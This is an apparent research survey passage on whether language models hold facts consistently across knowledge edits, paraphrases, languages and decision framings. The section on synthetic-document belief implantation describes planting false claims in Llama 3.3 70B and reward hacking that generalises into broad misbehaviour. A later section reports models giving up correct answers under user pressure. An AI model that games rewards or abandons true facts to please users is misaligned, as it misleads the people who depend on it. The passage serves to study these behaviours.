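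The researchers also tried putting the new fact in the prompt, after the words "Imagine that", instead of editing the weights. This worked better than ROME, by 29 points on average for LLaMA 7B. As with the reversal curse, models use a fact more flexibly when it is in the prompt than when it is stored in their weights. But even with the fact in the prompt, GPT-3 scored only 31.0% on logical generalization for popular subjects, compared with 100% on aliases.

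The high alias scores come from a filtered set of questions. When an edit changes a known fact, the filter keeps an alias question only if the model already gave the old answer under that alias. This excludes aliases like "Jack Back", under which the model never knew the fact. The scores therefore show that an edit usually carries over to names under which the model already knew the fact, which is a much weaker result than carrying over to all of the subject's names.

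### Aliases and consequences in later tests

Later studies used the same benchmark with newer models and methods. *ChainEdit* (Dong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) included LoRA, which fine-tunes a model by training a small number of added weights. *The Anatomy of an Edit* (Cao, Wang and Schütze, 2026) tested 120 edits, and Park and colleagues tested 100. The table gives percentage scores on facts about popular subjects.

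| Study | Method | Aliases | Logical generalization | Compositionality II |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues | MEMIT, GPT-2 XL | 100 | 6.7 | 21.2 |
| Dong and colleagues | MEMIT, Llama 3 8B | 75.7 | 18.6 | – |
| Dong and colleagues | LoRA, Llama 3 8B | 99.0 | 23.7 | – |
| Park and colleagues | AlphaEdit | 100 | 21.0 | 0 |
| Park and colleagues | MEMIT | 13.1 | 18.8 | 0 |
| Cao and colleagues | MEMIT, GPT-2 XL | 22 | – | 0 |
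| Cao and colleagues | MEMIT, Llama 2 7B | 79 | – | 3 |

The AlphaEdit row shows the pattern most clearly. The edit carried over to every alias tested, but to only about a fifth of the logical consequences and to none of the questions that described the subject instead of naming it. An edit can therefore hold across a subject's names, at least those the model already connects with the fact, and still mostly fail to change the model's answers about what follows from the fact. The LoRA row shows nearly the same gap with a different kind of editing.

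MEMIT's 13.1% on aliases is probably a sign of general damage rather than a real counterexample. In the same test MEMIT scored only 7.4% on preservation, so the edited model could rarely name the objects it had known before, such as Prince's real sister. Dong and colleagues got a far better alias score from MEMIT.

Comparisons between studies are unreliable. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026), which also used 100 edits about popular subjects, warns that the scores cover only edits that passed a check. In its tests, 18 to 99 edits passed, depending on the condition, so different methods were scored on different questions.

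MEMIT on GPT-2 XL scored 100% on aliases in Cohen and colleagues' study and 22% in Cao and colleagues', which shows how much the procedure can matter. Failed edits may partly explain the gap, since MEMIT made the intended change in only 55% of Cao and colleagues' cases and they seem to have counted the failures. But ROME succeeded in 96% of cases on the same model and still scored only 53% on aliases, so failed edits can't be the whole explanation. Cohen and colleagues' filter on questions may account for some of the rest.

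### Where an edit spreads

The zeros for Compositionality II may have the same cause as some ordinary two-hop failures, in which the model identifies the described entity too late. Llama 3 8B identified the entity at about layer 9 even on questions it answered correctly, and Park and colleagues edited earlier layers, 4 to 8, in a model of the same family.

Some results from Cao and colleagues fit this explanation. They split the log-probability of an answer into contributions from each layer and compared these before and after successful edits. Support for the new answer came mostly from attention in the middle and late layers, even when the edit had changed earlier layers. They then tested two methods that adjust the model's internal vectors in later layers as it runs, without changing its weights. These scored 24% to 45% on Compositionality II, while ROME and MEMIT scored 0% to 4%. However,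 the later-layer methods use a detector to decide which questions an edit applies to, which may account for some of the improvement. Timing also doesn't explain the 21.2% that Cohen and colleagues got from MEMIT on GPT-2 XL.

Edits also spread to facts that should stay the same. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured both effects in GPT-J. Averaged over five methods, edits changed 62.5% of the related facts that should have changed and 64.7% of those that should not have. Unwanted changes were more common when a fact's key was close to the edited fact's key. Wanted changes were most common at moderate closeness, and less common when the keys were very close but the new answers had to differ.

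We would expect roughly this from the formula for Δk′, in which an edit affects other keys according to how much they resemble the edited one. *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos* (2026) likewise found that overlap between the internal representations of two facts helps predict whether editing one will affect the other. *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (2026) looked at new facts that build on old ones. It found that whether a model can use a known fact in this way depends less on whether it can recall the fact than on how easily a linear function can read the fact from its internal vectors.

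Dong and colleagues write the consequences of an edit into the weights along with the edit itself, rather than relying on this kind of spread. Their system works out those consequences using rules collected from Wikidata, such as the rule that the First Lady is the president's spouse. The system raised MEMIT's logical generalization on Llama 3 8B from 18.6% to 58.7%. Like training on reversed sentences, it supplies the conclusions in advance, so the improvement doesn't show that the model can draw them. Huang and colleagues supplied the related facts as extra edits to every method they compared, which is why AlphaEdit scores 60.5% on logical generalization in their main test on Llama 3 but only 21% in Park and colleagues' test.

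### Beliefs implanted by synthetic documents

Another way to change a fact is to train the model on many documents written as if the new fact were true. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, compared this method with AlphaEdit and with persuasive prompts. They implanted 24 false claims, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B. For each claim, a language model wrote a detailed description of a world in which the claim was true, and then 40,000 news articles, textbook passages and other documents set in that world.

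One false claim was that cakes normally bake at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. To test how far the belief spread, the researchers asked for code for a smart oven, safety rules for a commercial bakery, and an estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget. Models trained on documents generally gave answers consistent with the false claim, as did models that were only given it in a prompt. AlphaEdit often instilled one aspect of a claim without the rest. The comparison slightly disadvantages AlphaEdit because the researchers had to break each description into single-sentence edits, though these covered much more than the bare claim.

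The prompted models mostly gave up the claim under pressure, for example when a second model argued against it over four turns. The models trained on documents mostly defended it, unless it contradicted basic knowledge. An ordinary linear classifier also grouped their internal states with those for true statements. A stricter classifier, trained on examples that included other implanted claims, still identified most of the false ones. Slocum and colleagues point out that it may be detecting quirks of the synthetic documents, such as more words that express surprise, rather than disbelief.

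It is hard to say how much of the spread was inference, because the description of each imaginary world included implications of the claim, so a model could have learned some of the consequences directly. The estimates are better evidence of inference, since the documents are less likely to have covered bakeries' maintenance budgets.

Even when a belief was well implanted, whether the model expressed it could depend on the question. One model learned that gravity follows an inverse cube law, under which doubling the distance divides the force by eight instead of four. It used this law to solve physics problems, but when asked to criticise a text that stated the law, it correctly called the law false. The model had plainly learned the claim, but it is much less clear whether it believed it.

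A later study, *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026), trained a model to treat any text inside a special tag in the prompt as true. This worked better than an ordinary prompt, but under repeated challenges the model still abandoned the false claims more easily than models trained on documents about a single fact.

Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, looked at how an edited belief affects what a model learns later, which questions can't reveal. Models that learn to cheat on their training tasks, which researchers call reward hacking, can start to misbehave much more broadly. A prompt that presents the cheating as acceptable during that training prevents this. Jose and Stastny tried to get the same effect in advance, with documents that described reward hacking as acceptable. The models came to describe it favourably, but still misbehaved broadly after learning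 to cheat. The documents could add new associations but had trouble overriding the existing one between cheating and bad character.

### What a rational reviser would do

All these tests depend on knowing what a model should believe after an edit. Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, argue that we often don't know this. Editing is a form of belief revision, and philosophers have not agreed on how a rational believer should revise. Under the classical theory, when new information contradicts old beliefs, a believer should give up the old beliefs that explain and inform the least, but there is no accepted method for identifying them.

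Suppose we edit a model to believe that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots. They could both be American, both Canadian, or both from somewhere else. A tester who then asks for Obama's nationality has no right answer to compare with the model's. Most edits that only deny something have the same problem. If we edit the model to believe that the British prime minister no longer lives at 10 Downing Street, the edit doesn't determine where the prime minister lives instead.

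This problem arises in RippleEdits when Prince is given a new sibling, Carminowe. Cohen and colleagues say that Prince's mother should not change, but they also give a rule that siblings have the same mother. If Carminowe's mother stays the same, the rule gives Prince a new mother. Both requirements can hold only if Carminowe's mother changes instead. Dong and colleagues discuss the same ambiguity for fathers. A new sibling relationship could reasonably mean that the first person's father adopted the second or that the second's father adopted the first, but not both.

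What follows from an edit also depends on things the edit leaves out. "The Space Needle is in London" comes with no source or evidence, so a reader might suspect an error, or a second tower with the same name. Hase and colleagues add that we want models to resist some false claims, and an edit doesn't show whether its claim is one of them. Rational believers with different background beliefs may also draw different conclusions from the same evidence, and testers rarely check what the model believed before the edit.

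To get a clear standard, Hase and colleagues built an artificial world from Wikidata in which, for example, a person's education determines the probabilities of their possible occupations. They trained a small model on text about this world and compared it with an ideal Bayesian reasoner, who estimates the probability of an occupation by

P(occupation | person) = Σ P(occupation | school) · P(school | person)

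where the sum runs over all schools. An edit that changes the school can therefore change the most likely occupation. In one case, the edit gave Grace Stone Coates a different university, which should have changed her most likely occupation from Hollywood producer to politician. The edited model learned the new university but not the new occupation. Across all the edits that should have changed such a second answer, it gave the edited fact correctly every time and the second answer only 1% of the time.

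The 1% figure is measured against an unusual standard. In the formula, statements about Coates's own occupation make no difference once we know her school, which is correct for this world because the researchers generated occupations from schools. In ordinary life, someone who had often read that Coates was a producer, and then learned that she had attended a different university, would sensibly go on believing that she was a producer, as the model did. So the result shows that the model failed to apply a rule of its artificial world, but not that it would revise badly by everyday standards.

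### When a missing consequence is a failure

A model clearly fails if it accepts an edit but misses a consequence that every reasonable way of accepting the edit includes. If Prince has a new sibling, so does Prince Roger Nelson, and Prince is a sibling of the new sibling. The founder of Paisley Park Records also has the new sibling, unless the model gives up the belief that Prince founded the label, which it has no reason to do. If the model knows that Prince is the founder, missing this consequence violates the known-identity version of closure. By this standard, the low scores on Compositionality II mostly reflect real failures.

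Logical generalization is harder to judge because some of its items allow several reasonable answers. A model that keeps Prince's mother the same after the edit may be inferring badly, or it may be assuming that Carminowe's mother changed instead. Answering that it doesn't know may be the best response. AlphaEdit's 21% therefore doesn't mean that the model reasoned badly in all of the other 79% of cases.

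Cohen and colleagues sorted 200 wrong answers for each combination of model and method, and many were abstentions. When LLaMA had the new fact in its prompt, 71% of its wrong answers were replies such as "unknown" or "a mystery", compared with 45% after a ROME edit. The benchmark scores these replies the same way whether or not they are reasonable. "Unknown" is a sensible answer when an edit has given a man a fictional sibling and the question is who his mother is, but a poor one when the question is who Prince Roger Nelson's siblings are.

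A model can also reason correctly from the edit and still get the wrong answer because another fact it relies on differs from Wikidata. Dong and colleagues give the example of someone who attended a certain university and therefore lived in its city. If the model places the university in a different city, it will infer the wrong location. They suggest dropping such questions, rebuilding them from the model's own version of the facts, or stating the missing fact in the prompt. These changes separate bad inference from differences over facts, but they don't help when there are several reasonable ways to revise.

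### Edited facts and learned facts

A failed edit may reflect the editing method more than how the model holds the facts it learned in ordinary training. Hase and colleagues point out that next-token training never requires a model to revise its beliefs, so it may have no mechanism for revising them. A few training steps that make "Cowboy Carter" a likely answer to a question about Beyoncé's latest album do not necessarily teach the model that she released it.

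Ordinary training also presents a fact in many forms, along with some of its consequences, and this seems to matter. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) taught new facts to two Qwen3 models, either by repeating the same sentence about a fact or by using restatements, questions and implications. On questions that required applying the fact or combining it with others, the models trained on repetition often gave answers that were only approximately right. Their accuracy was 26 to 28 percentage points higher under lenient marking than under strict marking, compared with a gap of 3 to 4 points after training on varied examples. A locate-then-edit method, which fits a new value to one sentence about one subject, is closer to the repetition.

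Some failed edits still provide evidence about ordinary learning. If a model worked out a consequence from the original fact each time, changing that fact should change the consequence. If the old consequence survives, the model has probably stored it separately, or the edit missed another copy of the original fact. Successful edits can also provide evidence. For example, an edit to Kim and colleagues' family-relation models also changed the reverse fact.

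This inference works only when the model still gives the old answer. Cohen and colleagues sorted a sample of wrong answers given after ROME edits, and 20.5% to 27% of them, depending on the model, were the old answer. The rest were abstentions, other wrong names or unrelated text, which may only show that the edit disturbed the network.

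## The same question in other words and in other languages

A tester can also keep the names in a question and change the words around them. "Homeland premiered on" and "Homeland originally aired on" should both be completed with Showtime, the television network. Like a reversed question, a paraphrase tests whether a model that knows a fact under one description also knows it under an equivalent one. But a paraphrase normally starts from the same thing and asks for the same thing as the original, so a failure is harder to excuse by calling the two questions different retrieval tasks. Translation changes nearly every word, often including the names.

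### Agreement between pairs of wordings

Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*, introduced a measure of consistency that counts pairs of wordings. They compiled ParaRel, a set of 328 sentence patterns that express 38 relations, such as being born in a place. For each fact, a model fills in the blank in every pattern for that relation, choosing from a list of possible answers. If there are n patterns, they form n(n − 1)/2 pairs, and the model's consistency on the fact is the share of pairs in which its two answers agree:

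C = Σ [aₖ = aₗ] / (n(n − 1)/2)

Here aₖ is the answer to wording k, the sum runs over all pairs, and the bracket is 1 if the two answers are the same and 0 if they differ.

Suppose a model completes four sentences about *Homeland* with "Showtime", "Showtime", "Showtime" and "HBO". Three of the six pairs of answers match, so consistency is 50%, although the model was right three times out of four. If it had answered "HBO" every time, it would have scored 100%, because the measure compares the answers only with each other, not with the correct answer. A baseline that always gave the most common answer for each relation was perfectly consistent but right only 23.1% of the time. The measure is stricter than the one for aliases in RedirectQA, which counted two different wrong answers as consistent.

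BERT-large, from 2018, was the most consistent model, at 61.1%. It answered 48.1% of the standard wordings correctly. It was right under at least one wording for 65.7% of facts, but under every wording for only 29.5%.

### Stable averages and unstable answers

Newer models are much more accurate, but their answers still change with the wording. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested thirteen models on paraphrases of questions from four benchmarks, with random sampling switched off. Average accuracy usually changed by less than five points. GPT-4.1 scored 76.3% on the original questions of TruthfulQA, a benchmark whose questions invite popular misconceptions, and 75.1% when scored by its most common result across all wordings. But the most common result differed from the original one on 9.1% of the questions, and results varied between wordings on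 21%. The average hardly moved because gains on some questions offset losses on others.

Some of this instability is unrelated to what the model knows. The researchers sorted answers to factual questions into correct, incorrect and not attempted. On SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, rewording changed the result for Qwen-3 1.7B on 21.8% of questions, although the model was right on only about 1%. Almost all of those changes must have been between a wrong answer and no answer, so the wording mostly affected whether the model guessed.

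Average accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell in all thirteen models when the problems were paraphrased, by 3.3 to 6.4 points. If rewording only added noise, some models should have improved, so the drop needs another explanation. The original wording may have been in the models' training data, or some paraphrases may have left out information needed to solve the problem.

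Faghih and colleagues conclude that when a model answers at least one wording correctly, it often knows the fact but fails to retrieve it reliably. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) similarly treats a right answer followed by a wrong answer to a paraphrase as a practical sign of unstable access to a fact. This interpretation is plausible for questions that are hard to guess, but less so for multiple choice, because a model that picked at random among four options for each of seven wordings would be right at least once 87% of the time.

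One attempted remedy is to have a model write its own paraphrases of a question before answering it. When Faghih and colleagues tried this with seven models on SimpleQA, six gave more correct answers. But GPT-3.5's correct answers rose only from 9.2% to 12.3%, while its wrong answers rose from 39.5% to 68.2%. It mainly guessed more often, and a smaller share of its attempts were correct. For GPT-4.1, that share rose slightly, which is better evidence that rephrasing helped it retrieve facts.

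### Separating the effect of wording from chance

Language models usually choose each token partly at random, so a model can give different answers to the same prompt. To show that wording matters, a tester has to ask the question several times in each wording and check whether the answers differ more between wordings than between repeats of the same wording.

Suppose a model answers correctly with probability p under one wording and q under another. Two answers to the first wording differ in correctness with probability 2p(1 − p), and two answers to the second with probability 2q(1 − q). One answer to each wording differs with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p). Subtracting the average rate within wordings from the rate between them gives

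p(1 − q) + q(1 − p) − [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] = (p − q)²

If the wording makes no difference, two answers disagree as often when the wording changes as when it stays the same. Otherwise, they disagree more often when it changes, and the excess is the square of the difference between the model's chances of being right under the two wordings. For example, if the model is right 90% of the time with one wording and 50% with the other, its answers disagree 34% of the time on average within a wording and 50% of the time between wordings, a difference of 0.16, or 0.4 squared.

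In *Revealing what benchmark scores hide*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1-Mini, Qwen-3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B. Each model answered about 400 questions from three benchmarks, with each question put in seven wordings and each wording asked five times. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, answers to different wordings disagreed significantly more often than repeated answers to the same wording. The exception was Llama 3.1 8B on SimpleQA, where it was right only about 1% of the time, which left little room for variation.

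On TruthfulQA, Qwen-3 8B's answers disagreed in 6.6% of repeats and in 17.2% of comparisons between wordings. By the formula, that excess would arise if the model always got one wording wrong and the other right in about one pair in ten, or if its chance of being right differed by less across more pairs. Repeats are still necessary when random sampling is turned off, because small variations in how the software runs can change an answer. In these tests, such variations changed the correctness of up to 4.9% of repeated answers, while a change of wording affected up to 16.4%.

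A tester who runs each prompt only once can easily mistake noise for an effect of the prompt. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) found that repeated sampling from the same model accounted for 34% of the variance in fluency, and the choice of prompt for 4%.

In their main experiment, Faghih and colleagues compared about twenty models on six benchmarks. The median model was right under some wordings and wrong under others for 55% of the questions in TruthfulQA and 37% of those in MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. On two mathematics benchmarks and a test of software tool use, the figures were 20% to 24%. These percentages depend on the number of wordings per question, typically seven to ten, because one inconsistent answer is enough to count a question.

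Reasoning before answering nearly closed GPT-5's gap on reversed questions, but it has mixed effects on paraphrases. With reasoning switched on, six Qwen-3 models answered an average of 78.3% of GSM8K problems correctly under every wording, up from 70.5%. On MMLU the same figure fell from 51.6% to 40.6%, although accuracy on the original wording dropped by only three points. Written reasoning can make up for a missing retrieval step, but it also gives the model more chances to reason differently each time.

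### Answers under pressure

A model may answer two wordings of a question correctly and still give up the answer when someone disagrees. In *Knowledge After Collapse*, Dutta, Patil and Bajaj (2026) started with 1,500 factual questions and kept only those each model answered correctly in both the original wording and a paraphrase. This left between 1.5% and 20.9% of the questions, depending on the model. Most of the others may have been dropped because the model didn't know the fact at all, so these figures don't measure inconsistency. A simulated user then argued for a false answer over four turns. Llama 3.2 3B adopted the false answer in 95.8% of cases and Qwen 3.5 9B in 55.4%.

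The fact was still in the models' weights. When the researchers questioned Llama 3.2 3B again in the cases where it had given in, it was right in 8.0% of them in the same conversation and 89.0% in a new one. The two prompts had different wordings, so a follow-up experiment kept the final question fixed. Llama was right in 16 of 46 cases with the full argument in context, and in 42 of 46 when the context held only the original question and a neutral acknowledgement. The context therefore determined whether Llama stated the fact. The follow-up found no clear effect of this kind in the Qwen and DeepSeek models it tested.

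The wording of the user's objection also mattered. Dutta and colleagues compared a standard one-turn objection with twelve others by two writers. On average, models adopted the false answer less often after the other objections, by 13 points for Qwen 3.5 4B, 22 for Llama 3.2 3B and 29 for a DeepSeek model. For the Qwen model, the rate for individual objections ranged from 22 points below that of the standard one to 8 points above it. By contrast, rewording the factual question made no clear difference after Llama had given in to a milder disagreement. Llama was right in 24 of 47 cases with the original question and 29 of 47 with a paraphrase, a gap that could easily be due to chance.

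### Stability among other beliefs

How easily a model gives up a belief may depend on what else it believes. A model might be equally confident that Paris is in France and that Oslo is in Norway, but also find it plausible that Oslo is in Sweden. Its belief about Oslo would then be more fragile. Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, define the stability of a belief P as

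γ(P) = (number of statements x for which Pr(P | x) > t) / (number of statements x)

where x runs over the other test statements that the model does not disbelieve, and t is the lowest probability of any statement it counts as believing. If P stays above t given 44 of 50 other statements, its stability is 0.88.

The researchers estimated these probabilities by applying classifiers to a model's internal vectors as the model processed sentences of the form "Given x, P". Across twelve models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, the median stability was 0.88 for city locations, 0.71 for the uses of medicines and 0.74 for word meanings.

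This measures something different from stability under rewording, but the two may overlap in practice. Nearly all the statements about cities are irrelevant to one another. The location of Surat has no bearing on whether Oslo is in Norway, so adding a statement about Surat should make no more difference than a harmless change of phrasing. If the estimate falls anyway, it is probably because the model or the classifier is oversensitive to the sentence, rather than because beliefs conflict.

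Dies and colleagues tested whether stability predicts behaviour by pairing beliefs that a model held with similar confidence and challenging each one three times. The less stable belief shifted more, on average, in 30 of the 36 combinations of model and subject. The 95% confidence interval for the difference was entirely above zero in only 11 combinations and entirely below zero in one. In the other 24, the effect could be zero.

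### When two wordings ask the same thing

A change of answer counts against closure under restatement only if the two wordings are equivalent. For a test of knowledge, a reasonable standard is that two questions are equivalent if every complete and correct answer to one is also a complete and correct answer to the other. Several things can make questions that look equivalent fail this standard:

- Emphasis. "Why did Napoleon invade Russia in 1812?" might ask why he chose Russia or why he chose that year. "Why was it in 1812 that Napoleon invaded Russia?" asks only about the year.
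- Presupposition. "In what year did Marie Curie win her Nobel Prize?" presupposes that she won one, and a model might answer "1903". "In what years did Marie Curie win Nobel Prizes?" calls for 1911 as well.
- What the question suggests about the asker. "How come the sky is blue?" could come from a child, while "What mechanism produces the blue colour of the sky?" suggests someone who wants to hear about the scattering of light.

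The asker's apparent background can justify a longer or simpler answer, but hardly a different date or city. Similarly, Elazar and colleagues treat two different cities as contradictory answers about someone's birthplace, but not a city and the country it is in.

Repeated sampling can rule out chance as the reason an answer changed, but it can't show whether the change was a mistake. In *When Stability Fails* (2026), a model picked out important genes from a set of experimental results. Two similar prompts each produced very stable lists over repeated runs, but the two prompts' lists differed. The prompts differed slightly in emphasis, so the model may have followed its instructions correctly both times. Similarly, in the study by Dutta and colleagues, a confident objection may give more reason to reconsider than a hesitant one, so a model that responds to them differently isn't necessarily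 inconsistent.

Researchers check that their paraphrases keep the original meaning. In the larger study, by Faghih and colleagues, one language model wrote the paraphrases, two others checked that they matched the original, and another program checked that each sentence implied the other. People agreed with these checks on 97% to 98% of 1,072 pairs. But if 2.5% of the accepted paraphrases changed the question, a question with six paraphrases would have a 14% chance of including at least one that was faulty. Such errors could account for part of the 20% or so of GSM8K problems on which results varied, but not for most of the 55% on TruthfulQA. Dutta and colleagues checked the paraphrases and false answers in 690 of their machine-generated test items by hand, and kept only 457 of the items.

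### Pierre and the two names of London

The same question arises when the equivalent descriptions are in different languages. Kripke, in *A Puzzle About Belief* (1979), imagines Pierre, a Frenchman who speaks only French and has heard wonderful things about London. He sincerely says "Londres est jolie" ("London is pretty"). Later he moves to an ugly part of London, learns English from his neighbours without translating from French, and comes to accept "London is not pretty". He still accepts "Londres est jolie", because he doesn't realise that he now lives in the city he heard about in France.

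Kripke's puzzle about what Pierre believes rests on two principles. One is disquotation, which takes us from the sentences Pierre accepts to what he believes. The other is translation: if a sentence is true in one language, its translation into another language is true too. The argument takes three steps:

1. Pierre accepts "Londres est jolie", so by disquotation in French, "Pierre croit que Londres est jolie" is true.
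2. By translation, Pierre believes that London is pretty.
3. Pierre accepts "London is not pretty", so by disquotation in English, he believes that London is not pretty.

Pierre therefore has contradictory beliefs. Even a brilliant logician in his position couldn't find the mistake by logic alone, because he doesn't know that Londres is London. The converse of disquotation leads us to contradict ourselves too. Since Pierre does not accept "London is pretty", it implies that he does not believe that London is pretty, but we have already concluded that he does.

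Pierre's case is a problem for anyone who explains Frege puzzles only by rejecting substitution, for example by saying that "Clark Kent" can't replace "Superman" in a report of Lois Lane's beliefs. The argument about Pierre leads to much the same trouble without ever replacing one name with another in the same language. Lewis (1981), in *What Puzzling Pierre Does Not Believe*, takes Kripke's main moral to be that whatever causes this puzzle may also cause the difficulties that philosophers usually blame on substitution. Nagasawa (2008), in *A Solution to Kripke's Puzzle*, points out that the puzzle doesn't need translation either, since the case of Paderewski, the pianist and statesman, arises within one language.

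A follower of Frege can reply that "Londres" and "London" have different senses for Pierre, so translating his sentence changes the belief it expresses. But "London" is the standard translation of "Londres", and we use it without trouble for every other French speaker. If one person's private associations could make that translation incorrect, we could rarely be sure that an English report of a French speaker's belief was correct.

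Lewis traces the puzzle to the assumption that the words after "believes that" give the exact content of the belief. He describes a possible world where the beautiful city Pierre heard about is Bristol, renamed in honour of a Sir Ogdred Londer and called "Londres" in French, while London has fallen into ruin. Everything Pierre believes could be true in that world, and he would not be surprised to learn that he lived in it, yet London is not pretty there. So "Pierre believes that London is pretty" may be a true report even if the content of his belief is not the proposition that London is pretty. Lewis's argument therefore leaves open whether contents are sets of possible worlds. *Kripke's Principle of Disquotation and the Epistemology of Belief Ascription* takes the more cautious view that we have no principled reason to ascribe either belief to Pierre.

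Someone who tests a language model in two languages relies on both of Kripke's principles. If the model affirms a claim in French and denies it in English, the principles imply that it has contradictory beliefs. Pierre gives conflicting answers because he doesn't know that "Londres" and "London" refer to the same city. That explanation doesn't apply, at least not in the same form, to a model that translates "Londres" as "London" whenever asked. The tester should therefore ask for the translation as well as the fact, just as someone testing aliases should ask whether the two names refer to the same person.

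### The same facts across languages

Early multilingual tests found large inconsistencies. *Factual Consistency of Multilingual Pretrained Language Models* (2022) translated ParaRel into 45 languages and found that models were less consistent across paraphrases in other languages than in English.

*Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs* (2026) compared the answers that Gemma 3 12B, gpt-oss-20b, Qwen 3 30B and Llama 4 Maverick gave in different languages. For each fact, the researchers drew ten answers at each of two levels of randomness, varied the wording, and converted all the answers into English. They then measured the distance between the answers in each pair of languages, which is zero if the model gives each answer as often in one language as in the other, and greatest if it never gives the same answer in both. They found that the models' answers differed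 systematically between languages. Sampling and varying the wording make it less likely that a single odd answer or sentence caused this result. But two small samples from the same language would also differ somewhat, so the distance between languages is most informative when compared with that baseline.

*Fair Fact-Checking* (2026) asked models to judge claims true or false and counted how many of their correct English judgements survived translation:

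consistency = 1 − P(wrong in the other language | right in English)

If a model judges 80 claims correctly in English and 60 of those correctly in Ukrainian, its consistency is 75%. Guessing would give about 50%, since there are only two possible answers. The measure also counts only claims that the model judged correctly in English, so it misses facts that the model knows in Ukrainian but not in English.

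A low score can mean that the model never learned to connect the fact with words in the other language. *PolyFact* (2026) cites studies of models' internal workings that found two other causes. A model may fail to turn the foreign question into the representation it shares between languages, or it may reach the right concept but fail to produce the right word for it. *Fair Fact-Checking* also trained a classifier for each language to separate true claims from false ones using the model's internal vectors. If the classifier succeeds where the model's own answers fail, the model has some of the information but doesn't use it.

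Flaws in the test can also affect the results. MLAMA, a widely used benchmark in 53 languages, combines sentence patterns and names that were translated separately. One of its Russian sentences therefore uses the masculine form of "was born" for a woman, the mathematician Sofya Kovalevskaya. In *Measuring the Effect of Disfluency in Multilingual Knowledge Probing Benchmarks*, Semenov and Sennrich (2025) tested Llama-2 7B on sentences built this way and on translations of the complete English sentences. They counted a fact as known if the model ranked the right answer above all the alternatives, of which there were up to 50. The table gives the percentage of facts it got right.

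| Language | Pattern with names inserted | Whole sentence, Google Translate | Whole sentence, ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian | 51.2 | 58.6 | 54.5 |
| Czech | 57.9 | 67.0 | 61.5 |
| Ukrainian | 48.8 | 52.5 | 49.2 |
| Croatian | 70.7 | 70.4 | 65.3 |

The model's score in Czech rose nine points although the model hadn't changed, so the older test understated what it knew. The score rose less in Ukrainian and not at all in Croatian, and Google's translations worked better than ChatGPT's in all four languages. Semenov and Sennrich found a similar pattern in five more languages, including Spanish and Vietnamese. They don't compare scores between languages because the benchmark covers different facts in each one, so their results can't show how much of a model's apparent disadvantage outside English comes from badly formed test sentences.

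When a model fails a fluently worded question in a language other than English, a tester can ask it to translate the question into English before answering. A right answer then shows that the fact is in the weights but the model failed to reach it from the original language. If the translation is correct but the answer is still wrong, the model probably doesn't know the fact in English either, though it may know it in a third language.

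## Equivalent bets, thresholds and statements: does one belief lie behind many answers?

A belief should affect choices as well as answers. Someone who thinks a patient probably has kidney disease should also recommend a test for it and accept a favourable bet on the diagnosis. If one belief lies behind all these responses, a tester should be able to infer the belief from some of them and use it to predict the others. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested this on nine language models. Their results are the strongest evidence so far that a single belief can lie behind a model's answers to differently framed questions.

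### Three versions of one decision

In one set of prompts, Smolin and Wilder gave the models a patient's age, weight, medical history and similar details. Three of the prompts then posed what is arguably the same decision:

- Threshold: screen the patient for chronic kidney disease if the probability that they have it is at least 33.3%.
- Costs: decide whether to screen, given that missing a case is twice as bad as screening a healthy patient.
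- Bet: accept or decline a bet that wins 2 points if the patient has the disease and loses 1 point otherwise.

Let p be the probability that the patient has the disease. Screening is a mistake only if the patient is healthy, so its expected loss is 1 − p. Not screening is a mistake only if the patient is ill, and that mistake counts double, so its expected loss is 2p. Screening is better when 2p > 1 − p, or p > 1/3. The expected gain from the bet is 2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1, which is also positive when p > 1/3.

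If a miss is r times as bad as a false alarm, or the bet pays r to 1, the threshold is 1/(r + 1). Smolin and Wilder also used ratios of 4, 9 and 19, which give thresholds of 20%, 10% and 5%.

The three versions are equivalent only for someone who cares about expected costs and points. A cautious person who put the probability at 40% might recommend screening but decline the bet, without having contradictory beliefs.

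### One hidden number for sixteen prompts

The four thresholds, each in three framings, made twelve prompts. A thirteenth asked for the decision without giving a threshold, costs or odds. The last three asked how likely the disease was, one as a number, one on a five-point verbal scale and one as a choice between five ranges.

Smolin and Wilder assume that a model has one hidden number z for each patient, between 0 and 1, which they interpret as its degree of belief that the patient has the disease. For a yes-or-no decision j, the chance that the model chooses "yes" (aⱼ = 1) is given by

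logit Pr(aⱼ = 1 | z) = αⱼ + βⱼ · logit(z)

where logit(z) = ln(z / (1 − z)), the logarithm of the odds. The numbers αⱼ and βⱼ belong to the prompt and stay the same for every patient, so only z can explain why the model treats two patients differently. βⱼ has to be positive, which means that a stronger belief always makes "yes" more likely. The model is equally likely to choose "yes" and "no" when logit(z) = −αⱼ/βⱼ, and this value of z is its actual threshold for the decision.

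Suppose the threshold is 1/3 and β is 3. The odds of "yes" are then (2z / (1 − z))³. The model screens a patient 11% of the time when z is 0.2, 50% when z is 1/3, and 89% when z is 0.5. With a larger β, it would switch more sharply from "no" to "yes".

The equation's form comes partly from *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026), which works out how beliefs and choices must be related in any roughly rational agent, whatever it wants. The agent's choices must shift in a consistent direction as its belief gets stronger. If anything else the agent knows about the outcome affects its choices, the belief must include that too.

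### How well one number predicts the answers

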